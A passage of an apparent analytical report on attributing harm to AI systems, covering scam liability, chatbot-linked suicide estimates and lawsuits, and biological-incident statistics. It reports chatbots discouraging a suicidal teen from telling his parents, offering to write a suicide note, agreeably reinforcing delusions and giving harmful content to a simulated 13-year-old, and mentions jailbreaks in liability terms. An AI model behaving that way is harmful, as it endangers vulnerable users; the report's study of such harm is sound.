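The last column is probably closest to reality for small models, because safety training is easy to undo and files are easy to copy. Tse and colleagues expect that only well-resourced groups will be able to afford to modify and run the largest open models, so those groups would carry a larger share. The developer's share would fall if a rival had published weights that served the gang equally well.

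A party with a small causal share of a harm may still be able to do a lot about it. Kapoor and colleagues consider it feasible to crack down on the distribution of models made specifically for sexual images of real people, even though nobody can withdraw the general image models behind them. A single host achieves little by removing such a model if others keep it, but a rule for all hosts could achieve much more.

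The Shapley value also ignores blame, so it treats a gang that sets out to rob people the same as a developer that published a research model, though most people would not. Legal scholars look at what each party should have foreseen and prevented. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a developer who argues that a user's jailbreak broke the chain of causation would have to prove who the user was and that he jailbroke the model, and possibly also that its safeguards had been good enough. A developer of open weights would struggle to prove even the user's identity. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that failing to test a model rigorously against jailbreaks would be strong evidence that the developer breached its duty of care.

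### From a trend to one victim

Courts usually deal with individual victims. One of the 135 people in the invented country sues and asks whether AI caused her loss. A common starting point is the attributable fraction, the share of observed harm that would not have occurred without the exposure:

attributable fraction = (RR − 1) / RR

The relative risk (RR) is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it. Here the exposure is living in a country where scammers have both models, so RR is 135/100, or 1.35. The attributable fraction, (RR − 1)/RR, is therefore 0.35/1.35, or 26%. This fraction exceeds one half only when RR is greater than 2.

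When a claimant must show that an exposure more likely than not caused the harm, some courts require the exposure to have at least doubled the risk. Under that rule, if AI raised the number of scam victims from 100 to 135, all 135 would lose their cases, although 35 of them would have kept their money without AI. If AI raised the number to 210, all 210 would win, including the 100 whom scammers would have reached anyway.

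The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins warned in the late 1980s that the attributable fraction need not equal the probability that the exposure caused a particular case. The fraction depends only on the total number of cases with and without the exposure, and those totals can stay the same even if different people are harmed. If AI adds 35 victims to the same 100 people who would have lost money anyway, the probability that AI caused a randomly chosen victim's loss is 26%. But scammers with AI may also choose different targets, and a chatbot may warn some people in time. If 60 of the original 100 escape and 95 others fall for the scam instead, there are still 135 victims and RR is still 1.35, but 95 of the 135, or 70%, would not have been victims without AI.

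Timing causes a similar problem. If AI lets scammers reach someone sooner, she may lose her savings in March instead of November. AI contributed to her loss, but she counts as one victim in that year's total either way. Greenland and Robins therefore distinguished excess cases from all cases in which the exposure played a causal role. The second group can be far larger.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl formalized the legal question as the probability of necessity, which is the probability that the harm would not have happened without the exposure, given that both occurred. It equals the attributable fraction if there is no confounding and the exposure never protects anyone. For AI and fraud, the second condition is doubtful, since people also use chatbots to check whether a message is a scam. If only the first condition holds, the attributable fraction is a lower limit, and in the invented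 country the probability could be anywhere from 26% to 100%.

### When neither model passes the but-for test

A victim who sues the developer of model A faces a further problem. Courts usually start with the but-for test and ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, show how to sort victims by what would have happened to them under each combination of two causes. If neither model ever protects anyone, their formulas give these limits for the 135 victims:

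| What would have happened | Victims |
|---|---|
| Scammed even without AI | 100 |
| Scammed if either model existed | 25 to 30 |
| Scammed only if A existed | 0 to 5 |
| Scammed only if B existed | 0 to 5 |
| Scammed only if both existed | 0 to 5 |

At least 25 of the 35 extra victims would still have lost their money if only one of the two models had been unavailable, whichever one it was. Neither A nor B is therefore a but-for cause of their losses, although the pair is.

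The problem is familiar from occupational disease, where the probabilities calculated for each cause can also add up to too much. In data that Luo and colleagues use, lung cancer risk was 0.12% without smoking or asbestos, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. For people exposed to both, the probability of necessity is 85% for smoking and 79% for asbestos. These add up to well over 100% because each exposure increases the effect of the other. For the two interchangeable AI models, the probability of necessity is under 4% each, but 26% for both together.

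Philosophers and computer scientists have looked for a definition of causation that handles such cases. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) illustrates one such definition with Suzy and Billy, who both throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Her throw is not a but-for cause, because without it Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. But the definition allows us to hold fixed something that actually happened, in this case that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. The bottle would then have survived without Suzy's throw, so her throw counts as an actual cause.

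If model A wrote a scammer's messages and model B was only available as a replacement, the definition would make A an actual cause of the scam, which fits most people's sense of what happened. But the definition also allows the fact that the scammer wrote nothing by hand to be held fixed, so A would count as a cause even if the scammer could easily have done without AI. The definition can identify whose model was involved in a case, but it doesn't measure how much harm the model added.

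Some courts relax the but-for test when several parties contributed to a harm. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that he would have fallen ill anyway, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. In *Sienkiewicz v. Greif* (2011), which Luo and colleagues discuss, exposure at work had raised a woman's risk of mesothelioma by only about 18% (an attributable fraction of 15%). The UK Supreme Court still held the employer fully liable because it had "materially increased the risk". Under that standard, a developer could not avoid liability by showing that its system had a low relative risk.

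If a court wanted to divide responsibility instead, it could use Luo and colleagues' baseline rule. Under this rule, a cause that was active alone bears all the responsibility for that case, and two active causes bear half each. This gives each AI model 13% of the responsibility and the background 74%, the same split as the Shapley value. Other rules give different results. For a worker who smoked and was exposed to asbestos at work, the four rules that Luo and colleagues compare put the share for asbestos between 30% and about 57%. All four use the same data, so choosing among them is a legal and moral decision.

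### Why market share is a poor guide

So far the victim has known which model the scammer used, but usually she would not. The best-known legal solution for cases where the producer is unknown comes from *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 1980. Judith Sindell blamed her cancer on DES, a synthetic hormone that her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made the drug, and she could not find out which had made her mother's pills. The court allowed her to sue manufacturers that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills.

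This was a reasonable estimate for DES because the companies sold essentially the same drug. A company with 10% of the sales had probably caused about 10% of the injuries. AI models differ much more, as Cantor and colleagues found when they tested them on questions about suicide.

Suppose model A handles 90 million conversations a year and contributes to one harm per million, while model B handles 10 million and contributes to 20 harms per million. A contributes to 90 harms and B to 200, so B accounts for 69% of the total with 10% of the market. Criminals can produce this difference in rates by choosing the model with weaker safeguards, even if the two are equally capable.

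A court would also struggle to measure the market, because nobody knows how much people use downloaded copies. Sales revenue would be an even worse measure, since a model that anyone can download for free may have none. In *Sindell*, the question was which company had made the pills, not whether the injuries would have happened without DES. The court in the invented country would first have to set aside the 100 victims whom scammers would have reached without AI, then divide the other 35.

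The rule could also discourage developers from keeping records. A developer with logs might find the scammer's messages in them and have to pay the whole claim. Without logs, a developer with 5% of the market would pay only 5% of the claim, so it would have a good reason to delete its logs early.

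## Chatbots and self-harm: from conversations to deaths

Suppose that 100 million people in the United States use chatbots and die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) gives a national rate of 14.2 deaths per 100,000 people for 2022. At that rate, about 14,200 chatbot users would die by suicide each year, or 273 a week, even if chatbots had no effect on anyone.

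Both inputs are rough. KFF's *Suicide Deaths* puts the suicide rate for 2024 at 13.7 per 100,000, which would mean 263 deaths a week among 100 million users. The number of users is probably higher, since Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) cites a survey in which about half of American adults and 64% of teenagers used chatbots. But users tend to be young, and some older groups have much higher suicide rates. Garnett and Zehner's *Changes in Suicide Rates in the United States From 2022 to 2023* (2025) reports a rate of 40.7 per 100,000 among men aged 75 and over in 2023. Any reasonable choice of inputs still gives hundreds of deaths a week.

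Some of these people will have talked to a chatbot about suicide shortly before they died. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Among 100 million weekly users, that would be 150,000 people. If their risk of suicide in the following week is 50 times the average user's, which is only a guess, about 20 of them will die by suicide within a week of such a conversation. Over a year, that would be more than 1,000 deaths after which relatives could find a recent conversation about suicide, even if the chatbot caused none of them. OpenAI warns that its system flags some conversations wrongly and that its estimate may change substantially.

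### Why chatbot users differ from other people

People in distress have good reasons to try a chatbot. It is available at any hour, is often free and won't alert their parents. Four in ten American teenagers who had a major depressive episode in the past year received no mental health services, according to *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*. Cantor and colleagues point out that the shortage of clinicians is worst in areas with the most suicides.

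RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports on a November 2025 survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21. Of these, 19.2% had turned to a chatbot when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% in a survey a year earlier, and 63% of those who did so had told nobody, according to HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 young people turn to AI chatbots* (2026). In a separate survey of 1,340 people aged 13 to 24, the heaviest users included many who had suffered bullying or violence at home, according to MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health*.

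This selection can make a harmless chatbot appear to cause suicides. In a hypothetical country of one million people, 100,000 are in severe distress. Their suicide rate is 100 per 100,000 a year, compared with 5 per 100,000 for everyone else. Chatbots don't affect anyone's risk, but 60% of the distressed people use them, compared with 20% of the others.

| | Chatbot users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
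| People in severe distress | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| Other people | 180,000 | 720,000 |
| Suicides a year | 69 | 76 |
| Suicides per 100,000 | 29 | 10 |

Users die by suicide at 2.9 times the rate of non-users. Someone who put that ratio into the attributable-fraction formula would blame chatbots for 65% of users' suicides, when the true figure is zero. The ratio would also pass the doubled-risk test that some courts apply.

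Surveys that ask about distress and chatbot use at the same time cannot show which came first. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the research has this weakness. It describes one exception, which followed Chinese adolescents over time. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health afterwards. That fits the selection explanation, though the study measured neither suicide attempts nor deaths, and a chatbot could be dangerous to a few users without shifting the average.

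What people use a chatbot for also seems to matter. In another study that Nagata and colleagues review, young adults who used AI for emotional support were more depressed and anxious than others, while those who used it for learning were less so. Comparing all users with all non-users would mix these two groups.

### Deaths that did not happen

A chatbot may also talk someone out of suicide. Elbarbary and colleagues describe a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, in which 3% (about 30 students) said the app had halted their suicidal thoughts. This finding relies on the students' own judgment of what halted those thoughts, and Elbarbary and colleagues rate the survey's risk of bias as high.

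Even if all 30 were right, the number of deaths prevented could be small. About 13.2 million American adults seriously consider suicide in a year, and about 49,000 people die by suicide, which is roughly one death for every 270 adults who consider it. At that ratio, 30 people correspond to about a tenth of a death. These students may have been in much greater danger than average, but the survey can't show that.

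Deaths that a chatbot prevents don't lead to complaints, news stories or lawsuits. If a chatbot led to 200 deaths a year and prevented 300, it would save 100 lives on balance, but investigators could find at most the 200 deaths, and each of those families would have a real grievance. If the company then made the chatbot refuse all discussion of suicide, it might lead to only 50 deaths a year but prevent only 20. Reported deaths would fall by three-quarters, while 130 more people would die each year overall.

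Refusing too much is a risk. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which only 4% of chatbots' responses to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based advice on prevention. In another study it reviews, researchers interviewed adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. None had called a crisis line after the chatbot suggested it, and some had found the suggestion distressing. Zuromski and colleagues work for Crisis Text Line, which offers human support by text message.

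### From 0.15% of users to millions of conversations

Because deaths are rare and have many causes, Mengesha and colleagues estimated a more common outcome, the number of conversations a year in which an American user sought support and a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. Their framework requires the analyst to define the question before looking for data, including who is at risk, what exposes them, what counts as harm and over what period. They then calculated their estimate from OpenAI's figures in three steps.

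1. They took ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, scaled the number up to cover other chatbots using each company's share of web traffic, and assumed that 18% of users were in the United States. This gave about 34 million weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
2. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week.
3. They assumed that chatbots responded poorly in 60% of those conversations until July 2025, in 20% during August and September, and in 8% from October. These shares follow OpenAI's test results for successive models.

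| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a poor response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a poor response | 60% | 33% | almost halved |

Harm per exposure therefore fell to 1.7/3, or about 0.57, of its earlier level. (The paper prints this fraction upside down, as 3/1.7.)

The fall in harm per exposure comes entirely from the third step. If the true share were 0.3% in both years instead of 0.15%, both rows of conversations would double, but the share of poor responses would stay the same.

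The share of poor responses fell from 60% to 33%, so total harm rose only if conversations grew by more than a factor of about 1.8. Mengesha and colleagues' factor of 3 assumes that the share of users in crisis stayed constant while the number of users grew, but OpenAI published that share only once, in October 2025. In the two surveys of young people, the proportion who sought help from a chatbot grew by a factor of only about 1.5 in a year. If conversations had grown by that factor, the number of poor responses would have fallen. But the surveys cover one age group and much milder distress, so they don't refute the factor of 3.

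The yearly totals also hide a reversal during 2025. The inputs used by Mengesha and colleagues give about 31,000 poor responses a week in January 2024, roughly 140,000 in July 2025 and about 29,000 in December 2025. On these assumptions, the weekly number was slightly lower at the end than at the start, although use had grown sevenfold. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot detect a spike and reversal within a period. Someone who compared the two Decembers would have reported a fall in total harm instead of a rise.

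### How far to trust the estimate

The poor-response rates come from conversations that OpenAI chose because models were likely to handle them badly. OpenAI states that these rates do not represent ordinary traffic, so the figures of 2.4 million and 4 million are probably too high. Failure rates also depend heavily on the test. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 failed 23% of one set of hard conversations about suicide and self-harm. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, it failed 12.6% of a different test of conversations about users' intent to harm themselves.

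If the real failure rate was a tenth of the assumed one in both years, there were 240,000 poor responses in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025, and the trend is unchanged. The trend would be wrong only if ordinary conversations improved at a different pace from the hard ones. OpenAI estimates that its updates cut poor responses to conversations about suicide in real traffic by 65%. That is close to the 60% fall, from 20% to 8%, that Mengesha and colleagues assume for autumn 2025, although both figures come from OpenAI. Experts also don't fully agree on what a poor response is, as the clinicians who rated answers for OpenAI agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time.

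A bigger weakness is that Mengesha and colleagues apply ChatGPT's rates to every other chatbot. ChatGPT's share of users fell from about 80% to about 60% over the two years, so the assumption covers more and more conversations that OpenAI never measured. As of May 2026, Google had not published how many Gemini users have such conversations. Chatbots do differ in how they answer questions about suicide. In a test of 9,000 answers, which Elbarbary and colleagues review, the odds of a direct answer were twice as high for Claude as for ChatGPT and less than a tenth as high for Gemini.

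If ChatGPT handled two-thirds of the 12 million conversations in 2025 and improved as assumed, while the other chatbots kept responding poorly 60% of the time all year, there would have been about 5.1 million poor responses. Harm per exposure would have fallen to 0.70 of its earlier level instead of 0.57. It would still have fallen because most of the conversations were with ChatGPT, but this may not hold for teenagers, many of whom use companion apps. Zuromski and colleagues report that these apps do worse than general-purpose chatbots in simulated crises involving adolescents.

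Mengesha and colleagues express their doubts as probabilities. They treat the number of poor responses as uncertain by a factor of 2 in either direction and the number of conversations by a factor of 1.5, which are themselves rough guesses, then draw random values within those ranges. With these inputs, about 82% of draws come out as "mitigating" (use grew and harm per use fell) and 14% as "escalating" (harm per use rose and use did not fall). The researchers reduce both figures because the draws disagree about the direction of the trend, and they report 58.6% for mitigating, 9.8% for escalating and 31.6% for "unclassifiable".

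These numbers count responses, not injuries. In 2024, 48,824 people in the United States died by suicide, so the estimate implies 49 poor responses for every suicide. Even if a different poor response had preceded each of those deaths, 98% of poor responses would not have been followed by a death. A response that fails to mention a crisis line to someone who feels better the next morning counts as one harm, and so does a response that encourages suicide in someone who dies that night. If safeguards eliminated the first kind of failure but not the second, harm per exposure would fall sharply, but deaths might hardly change.

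### Where the same framework works better, and where it fails

The other cases to which Mengesha and colleagues apply their framework show how much the answer depends on who has to keep records.

| Question | Harm, earlier and later period | Exposure, earlier and later period | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor responses about self-harm | 2.4 million, 4 million | 4 million, 12 million conversations | Mitigating, 58.6% |
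| Incidents with automated vehicles | 537, 1,021 | 57 million, 187 million miles | Mitigating, 91% |
| AI-enabled breaches at large financial firms | 117, 50 breaches of any kind | Unknown | Unclassifiable |

American companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to the government, and the industry publishes how far the vehicles drive. Incidents per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. The mileage is partly an estimate, but a maker can easily tell whether a vehicle was its own. The remaining problem, which chatbots share, is accounting for the harm that would have happened anyway. Mengesha and colleagues note that a full analysis would subtract the crashes that human drivers would have caused on the same trips.

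Mengesha and colleagues could not tell whether harm from cyberattacks had risen. Recorded breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50, while breaches in the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The sector figures include hundreds of firms of unknown size, so the fall at large firms may be noise. No source separated attacks that used AI from those that did not, and they assumed that nearly all sophisticated attackers now use it. They also had no count of failed attacks. A chatbot company can search its users' conversations for signs of crisis, but nobody has a comparable record of every attempt to break into a bank.

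### What patients' records, news stories and surveys can show

Doctors' notes are more direct evidence of real harm than test results are. Researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", according to Aarhus University's *New research*. They found 38 patients whose illness appeared to have worsened because of chatbot use. *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* reports that worsening delusions were the most common problem, but some cases involved suicidal thoughts or eating disorders.

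The 38 cases are about 7 in every 10,000 patients, but this is not the risk of using a chatbot, because the researchers did not know how many of the 54,000 patients used one. They would also have missed any patient who never mentioned using a chatbot, or whose doctor wrote only "Gemini". They also found patients who used chatbots in ways that may have helped, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

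The number of such notes rose over time. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who leads the research group, attributes part of the rise to greater awareness among staff, the same problem that affects the FBI's AI label. He also believes the 38 cases are "the tip of the iceberg". If both are true, neither the total nor its growth is a good guide to the actual harm. The study gives a clinical reason to take the danger seriously, especially for people with delusions, because a chatbot may simply agree with them. The researchers say it does not document a direct causal link.

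News stories have a more obvious bias towards the worst outcomes. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) analysed 71 articles published between September 2025 and January 2026 about 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with enough detail, 35 concerned a suicide. Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 articles, and only one relied on police or medical documents. These figures count articles, so a death reported in ten articles counts ten times.

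ChatGPT appeared in 72% of the articles and Character.AI in 14%, but ranking the two products by these numbers would be a mistake. ChatGPT has most of the market, and Chung and colleagues' extra searches included "ChatGPT suicide" and "character AI suicide" but named no other product. They took only the first 100 results of each search, in English or French. As they point out, they had no count of users or conversations, so the percentages describe reporting and cannot show how often chatbots do harm. The articles do show what alleged harm can look like, including long, intense conversations with vulnerable users, which may help other researchers decide what to test.

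Surveys can reach people whose experiences never make the news. Nagata and colleagues describe a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. Thirteen-year-olds were more likely than older teenagers to report such encouragement, according to Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*.

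These percentages are surprisingly high compared with OpenAI's. Even if a different 0.15% of users had a conversation with signs of suicidal planning each week, the total over a year would be less than 8% of users, and most of them would presumably not receive encouragement. The two sources are not directly comparable, because the survey covers teenagers and all chatbots, including companion apps, while OpenAI counts only explicit signs of planning or intent. Some teenagers may also have counted a dark joke, a role-play or an answer they found unhelpful, but nobody can check how many did without seeing the conversations.

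If the survey is roughly right, exposure to bad advice is common among teenagers. The survey cannot show how many of them harmed themselves as a result, or how many would have done so without a chatbot. Repeating it every year with the same questions would show whether this exposure is becoming more common, which none of the other sources can do well.

### What the national figures show

The number of suicides in the United States barely changed as chatbots spread. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports 48,824 suicides in 2024 and 48,789 in 2025, though the 2025 figure is provisional and may rise a little. The yearly total peaked at 49,476 in 2022, and ChatGPT was not released until late that year.

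This is good evidence against an enormous effect in either direction, but weak evidence against a moderate one, because deaths might have fallen without chatbots. KFF suggests that the 988 crisis line, better access to care and growing distance from the pandemic may have contributed to the small decline since 2022. If these factors prevented another 500 deaths in 2025 and chatbots caused 500, the total would be just as flat.

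Hospital visits are more frequent than deaths and appear in the data sooner. *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts* (Singichetti, Cammack and colleagues, 2026) reports 833,335 such visits from 2021 to 2025 at American hospitals with consistent reporting. Its figures for 12- to 17-year-olds are the most relevant, because young people took up chatbots fastest.

| Year | Monthly visits for suspected suicide attempts | Monthly visits for any reason | Suspected attempts per 10,000 visits |
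|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3,800 | 381,394 | 99.6 |
| 2022 | 3,540 | 427,278 | 82.9 |
| 2023 | 3,391 | 433,541 | 78.2 |
| 2024 | 3,225 | 440,170 | 73.3 |
| 2025 | 3,295 | 417,568 | 78.9 |

Someone could use this table to argue that chatbots were beneficial or harmful, depending on the years they chose. The proportion fell by 20.8% from 2021 to 2025, while chatbots went from almost unknown to commonplace. But most of the fall had happened by 2022, and ChatGPT was not released until 30 November of that year. Singichetti and colleagues mention the easing of adolescents' sense of isolation during the pandemic as one possible reason for the fall.

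The proportion then rose by almost 8% from 2024 to 2025, while chatbot use was growing fast. Most of that rise occurred because visits for all other reasons fell, while visits for suspected attempts grew by only about 2%. A milder flu season, for example, would raise the proportion even if suicide attempts did not increase.

Older adults further complicate the comparison. Among people aged 55 to 64, the proportion of visits for suspected attempts rose by 15.2% from 2021 to 2025, although they probably use chatbots less than teenagers do. Using them as a control group would suggest that something had protected teenagers, but this is weak evidence that chatbots did, because the pandemic affected the two groups differently. The data also leave out self-harm without suicidal intent and people who never went to hospital, and they don't record chatbot use.

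Better evidence would come from recording a large group of people's distress before they start using a chatbot and then tracking what happens to them. In August 2026, Zuromski and colleagues wrote that no prospective research had examined how chatbot conversations affect young people's suicide risk. In most of the studies they reviewed, researchers typed invented messages into chatbots and rated the answers. In one, researchers posed as a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm, and the chatbot gave them harmful content 44% of the time. Such tests can show that a product is defective, but they don't measure harm to real teenagers.

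The chatbots in a long study of this kind will have changed by the time the results are reported. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes new training and short safety notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. In OpenAI's tests, safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. A death in 2024 and a death in late 2026 could therefore both be linked to "ChatGPT" even though the two users were talking to very different systems.

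### Arguing from a transcript

Lawsuits instead argue causation from an individual death and the person's conversations with a chatbot. Zuromski and colleagues summarise two of the best-known deaths. In 2024, a 14-year-old died by suicide after months of talking to a chatbot that had discussed suicide with him at length without urging him to talk to his family or a professional. In 2025, a 16-year-old died after a chatbot had discouraged him from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts and offered to write a suicide note.

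Families in such cases rely on the sequence of messages. The transcript shows that the person confided in the chatbot and how it replied, and the dates show how close the last exchange was to the death. The wrongful death suits allege that the chatbots lacked adequate safeguards and contributed to users' mental health problems, according to Mengesha and colleagues. OpenAI's own statements can support the claim about safeguards. In *Helping people when they need it most*, the company acknowledges that ChatGPT has sometimes given answers that go against its safeguards and has failed to block some content because its software underestimated how serious the content was.

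Besides identifying the product, a transcript can show a specific way the chatbot may have made a difference. If a boy writes that he is thinking of telling his mother and the chatbot talks him out of it, the counterfactual question narrows to whether he would otherwise have told her and whether she could have kept him safe. A court can hear evidence on both points. The argument is weaker if the transcript shows only that an unhappy person talked to a chatbot for months, because many unhappy people do that and survive.

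Even a damning transcript cannot show what the same person would have done with a different chatbot or with none. It also leaves out most of what else was happening in the person's life, such as an argument at home or a change of medication. A defence lawyer could use those gaps to argue that the death would have happened anyway, and a family's lawyer could reply that safeguards should protect vulnerable users in particular.

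On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. Iowa's attorney general also accused it of "coaching people to commit suicide". Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September, and OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits.

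AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the eight suits rely on consumer protection laws. Such laws generally concern whether a company misled its customers or treated them unfairly. The states may therefore win by showing that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it knew otherwise, without proving that it caused any particular death. Transcripts would then serve as examples of what the product does. States have already won $942 million from Meta with a similar strategy. A victory over OpenAI might not include any finding on how many people ChatGPT had harmed.

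OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect. It pointed to parental controls and break reminders, and called for industry-wide rules. It had also launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. The reply addresses the charge of recklessness more than causation. ChatGPT could have better safeguards than its competitors and still have harmed people, and a safeguard introduced in August 2026 cannot have helped someone who died in 2025.

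If a jury correctly decided that one young man would be alive had ChatGPT responded differently, that would establish a cause of only one death. To show a trend, someone would also need to know how many similar deaths occurred each year, how many the chatbot prevented and how much its use had grown. Lawyers have no reason to collect a representative sample of conversations, and cases in which a chatbot helped someone are unlikely to reach them.

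A flat national suicide count also doesn't show that chatbots caused no deaths, so OpenAI could not answer that young man's family by pointing out that suicides were flat in 2025. If chatbots caused 300 deaths that year and prevented 300 others, they would have no net effect on the count, but 300 families could each have a strong case.

Counting lawsuits would not reveal the trend either. A widely reported case can lead other families to sue over deaths from years earlier, so the number of lawsuits could rise even in a year when chatbots have become safer.

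## Biological incidents and the smallest effect that statistics can show

Deliberate biological attacks are so rare that there is hardly any trend to examine, unlike suicides, which are so common that a chatbot's effect could go unnoticed among them. One of the main datasets, kept by the National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START) at the University of Maryland, contains 28 attacks or attempted attacks with a biological agent over about 35 years.

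### What counts as a biological incident

START's database covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear events. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) lists its three conditions for including an event: it must be intentional, it must involve violence or a plan or threat of violence, and the people behind it must not have been under a state's control. The database excludes purely criminal events. It includes plots, so a plot that police stop at the planning stage counts as one event, the same as the poisoning of a crowd.

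Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, reports 593 events from 1990 to 2024. About 132 involved a biological agent, but someone used the agent or tried to in only 28 of those. About half of the biological events involved toxins such as ricin, which are poisons that living things produce. Since 2011, START has recorded no attack with a biological agent other than a toxin. The gravest fears about AI concern contagious diseases, and toxins don't spread from person to person.

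Other counts differ because they use different definitions. The Global Terrorism Database lists only 38 biological events among more than 200,000, according to an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. START has begun a separate database of criminal events.

| | Period | Biological events | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| START, with plots | 1990–2024 | about 132 | 3.8 |
| START, attacks and attempts only | 1990–2024 | 28 | 0.8 |
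| START, criminal events, with plots | mostly 2014–2023 | 29 | about 3 |
| Global Terrorism Database | 1970–2019 | 38 | 0.8 |

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites estimates from 0.35 to 3.5 biological incidents a year, and notes that many recorded events are hoaxes, threats or attacks that hurt nobody. An analyst who switched sources could find a tenfold rise when the actual rate had not changed. Counts also depend on how a source treats motive. Five toxin attacks have targeted the US president since 2012, but START's main database excludes four of them as criminal.

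### How suspected cases reach the authorities

Some biological attacks are discovered because people fall ill. Doctors and laboratories report certain diseases to public health officials, who must work out whether an outbreak is natural. *Epidemiology of Pathogens Listed as Potential Bioterrorism Agents, the Netherlands, 2009‒2019* (Broertjes, Franz and colleagues, 2023) calculates how often such diseases occur in the Netherlands without an attack. Q fever was the most common, because of an epidemic from 2007 to 2010. A Dutch doctor who saw another case in 2010 would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

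Officials can misjudge the cause of an outbreak. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella, and 751 people fell ill. Health investigators at first blamed food handlers. They learned that the contamination was deliberate only about a year later, when the group's leader accused some of his followers.

Toxin cases often begin with a tip to the police instead. In January 2024, someone anonymously told an Arkansas sheriff's office that a man might have poisoned himself and his mother. The office contacted the FBI, whose agents arrested him on suspicion of producing ricin, according to 5NEWS.

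START's researchers use only public sources and do not interview investigators, so the database will miss any plot that a security service stops and keeps secret. Of the criminal events, 62% took place in the United States, which Binder attributes largely to the country's accessible court records. Cases can take years to become public, so the researchers go back and add older ones. The University of Maryland's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search* lists its last update as 31 December 2024, so it does not cover 2025 or 2026.

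### What a few events can show

Suppose attacks happen independently of one another, at an average rate of λ a year. The chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. After n years without an attack, the 95% upper limit on the yearly rate is therefore

λ = 3/n

Three years without an attack are compatible with a true rate of one attack a year. START recorded no attack with a virus or bacterium from 2012 until its data collection ended in mid-2024. Those 12.5 years give an upper limit of 0.24 attacks a year, or about one every four years. The rate could also have changed substantially within that period. If it had risen tenfold at the start of 2022, from 0.02 to 0.2 attacks a year, the chance of no attack between then and mid-2024 would still have been 61%.

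A handful of attacks would be nearly as hard to interpret. Suppose the normal rate is 0.5 attacks a year, a guess that is lower than START's long-run average because events of all kinds have become rarer since about 2000. Three years would then bring 1.5 attacks on average, or three if the rate doubled. An analyst who raised the alarm at three or more attacks would have about a 19% chance of a false alarm if the rate had not changed, and a 42% chance of missing a real doubling.

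More years of data make an increase in attacks easier to detect, but only slowly. Over 20 years, 16 or more attacks would be hard to explain by chance, and a doubled rate would produce at least that many 84% of the time. The model would have been retired long before then.

Real attacks are not independent either. China reported 22 events by a single group in 1998, and Binder traces other surges in the database to the Aum Shinrikyo cult in Japan and to the Islamic State. One group could carry out three biological attacks in a few months, so the actual risk of a false alarm is higher than 19%.

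### Why a large count still needs a baseline

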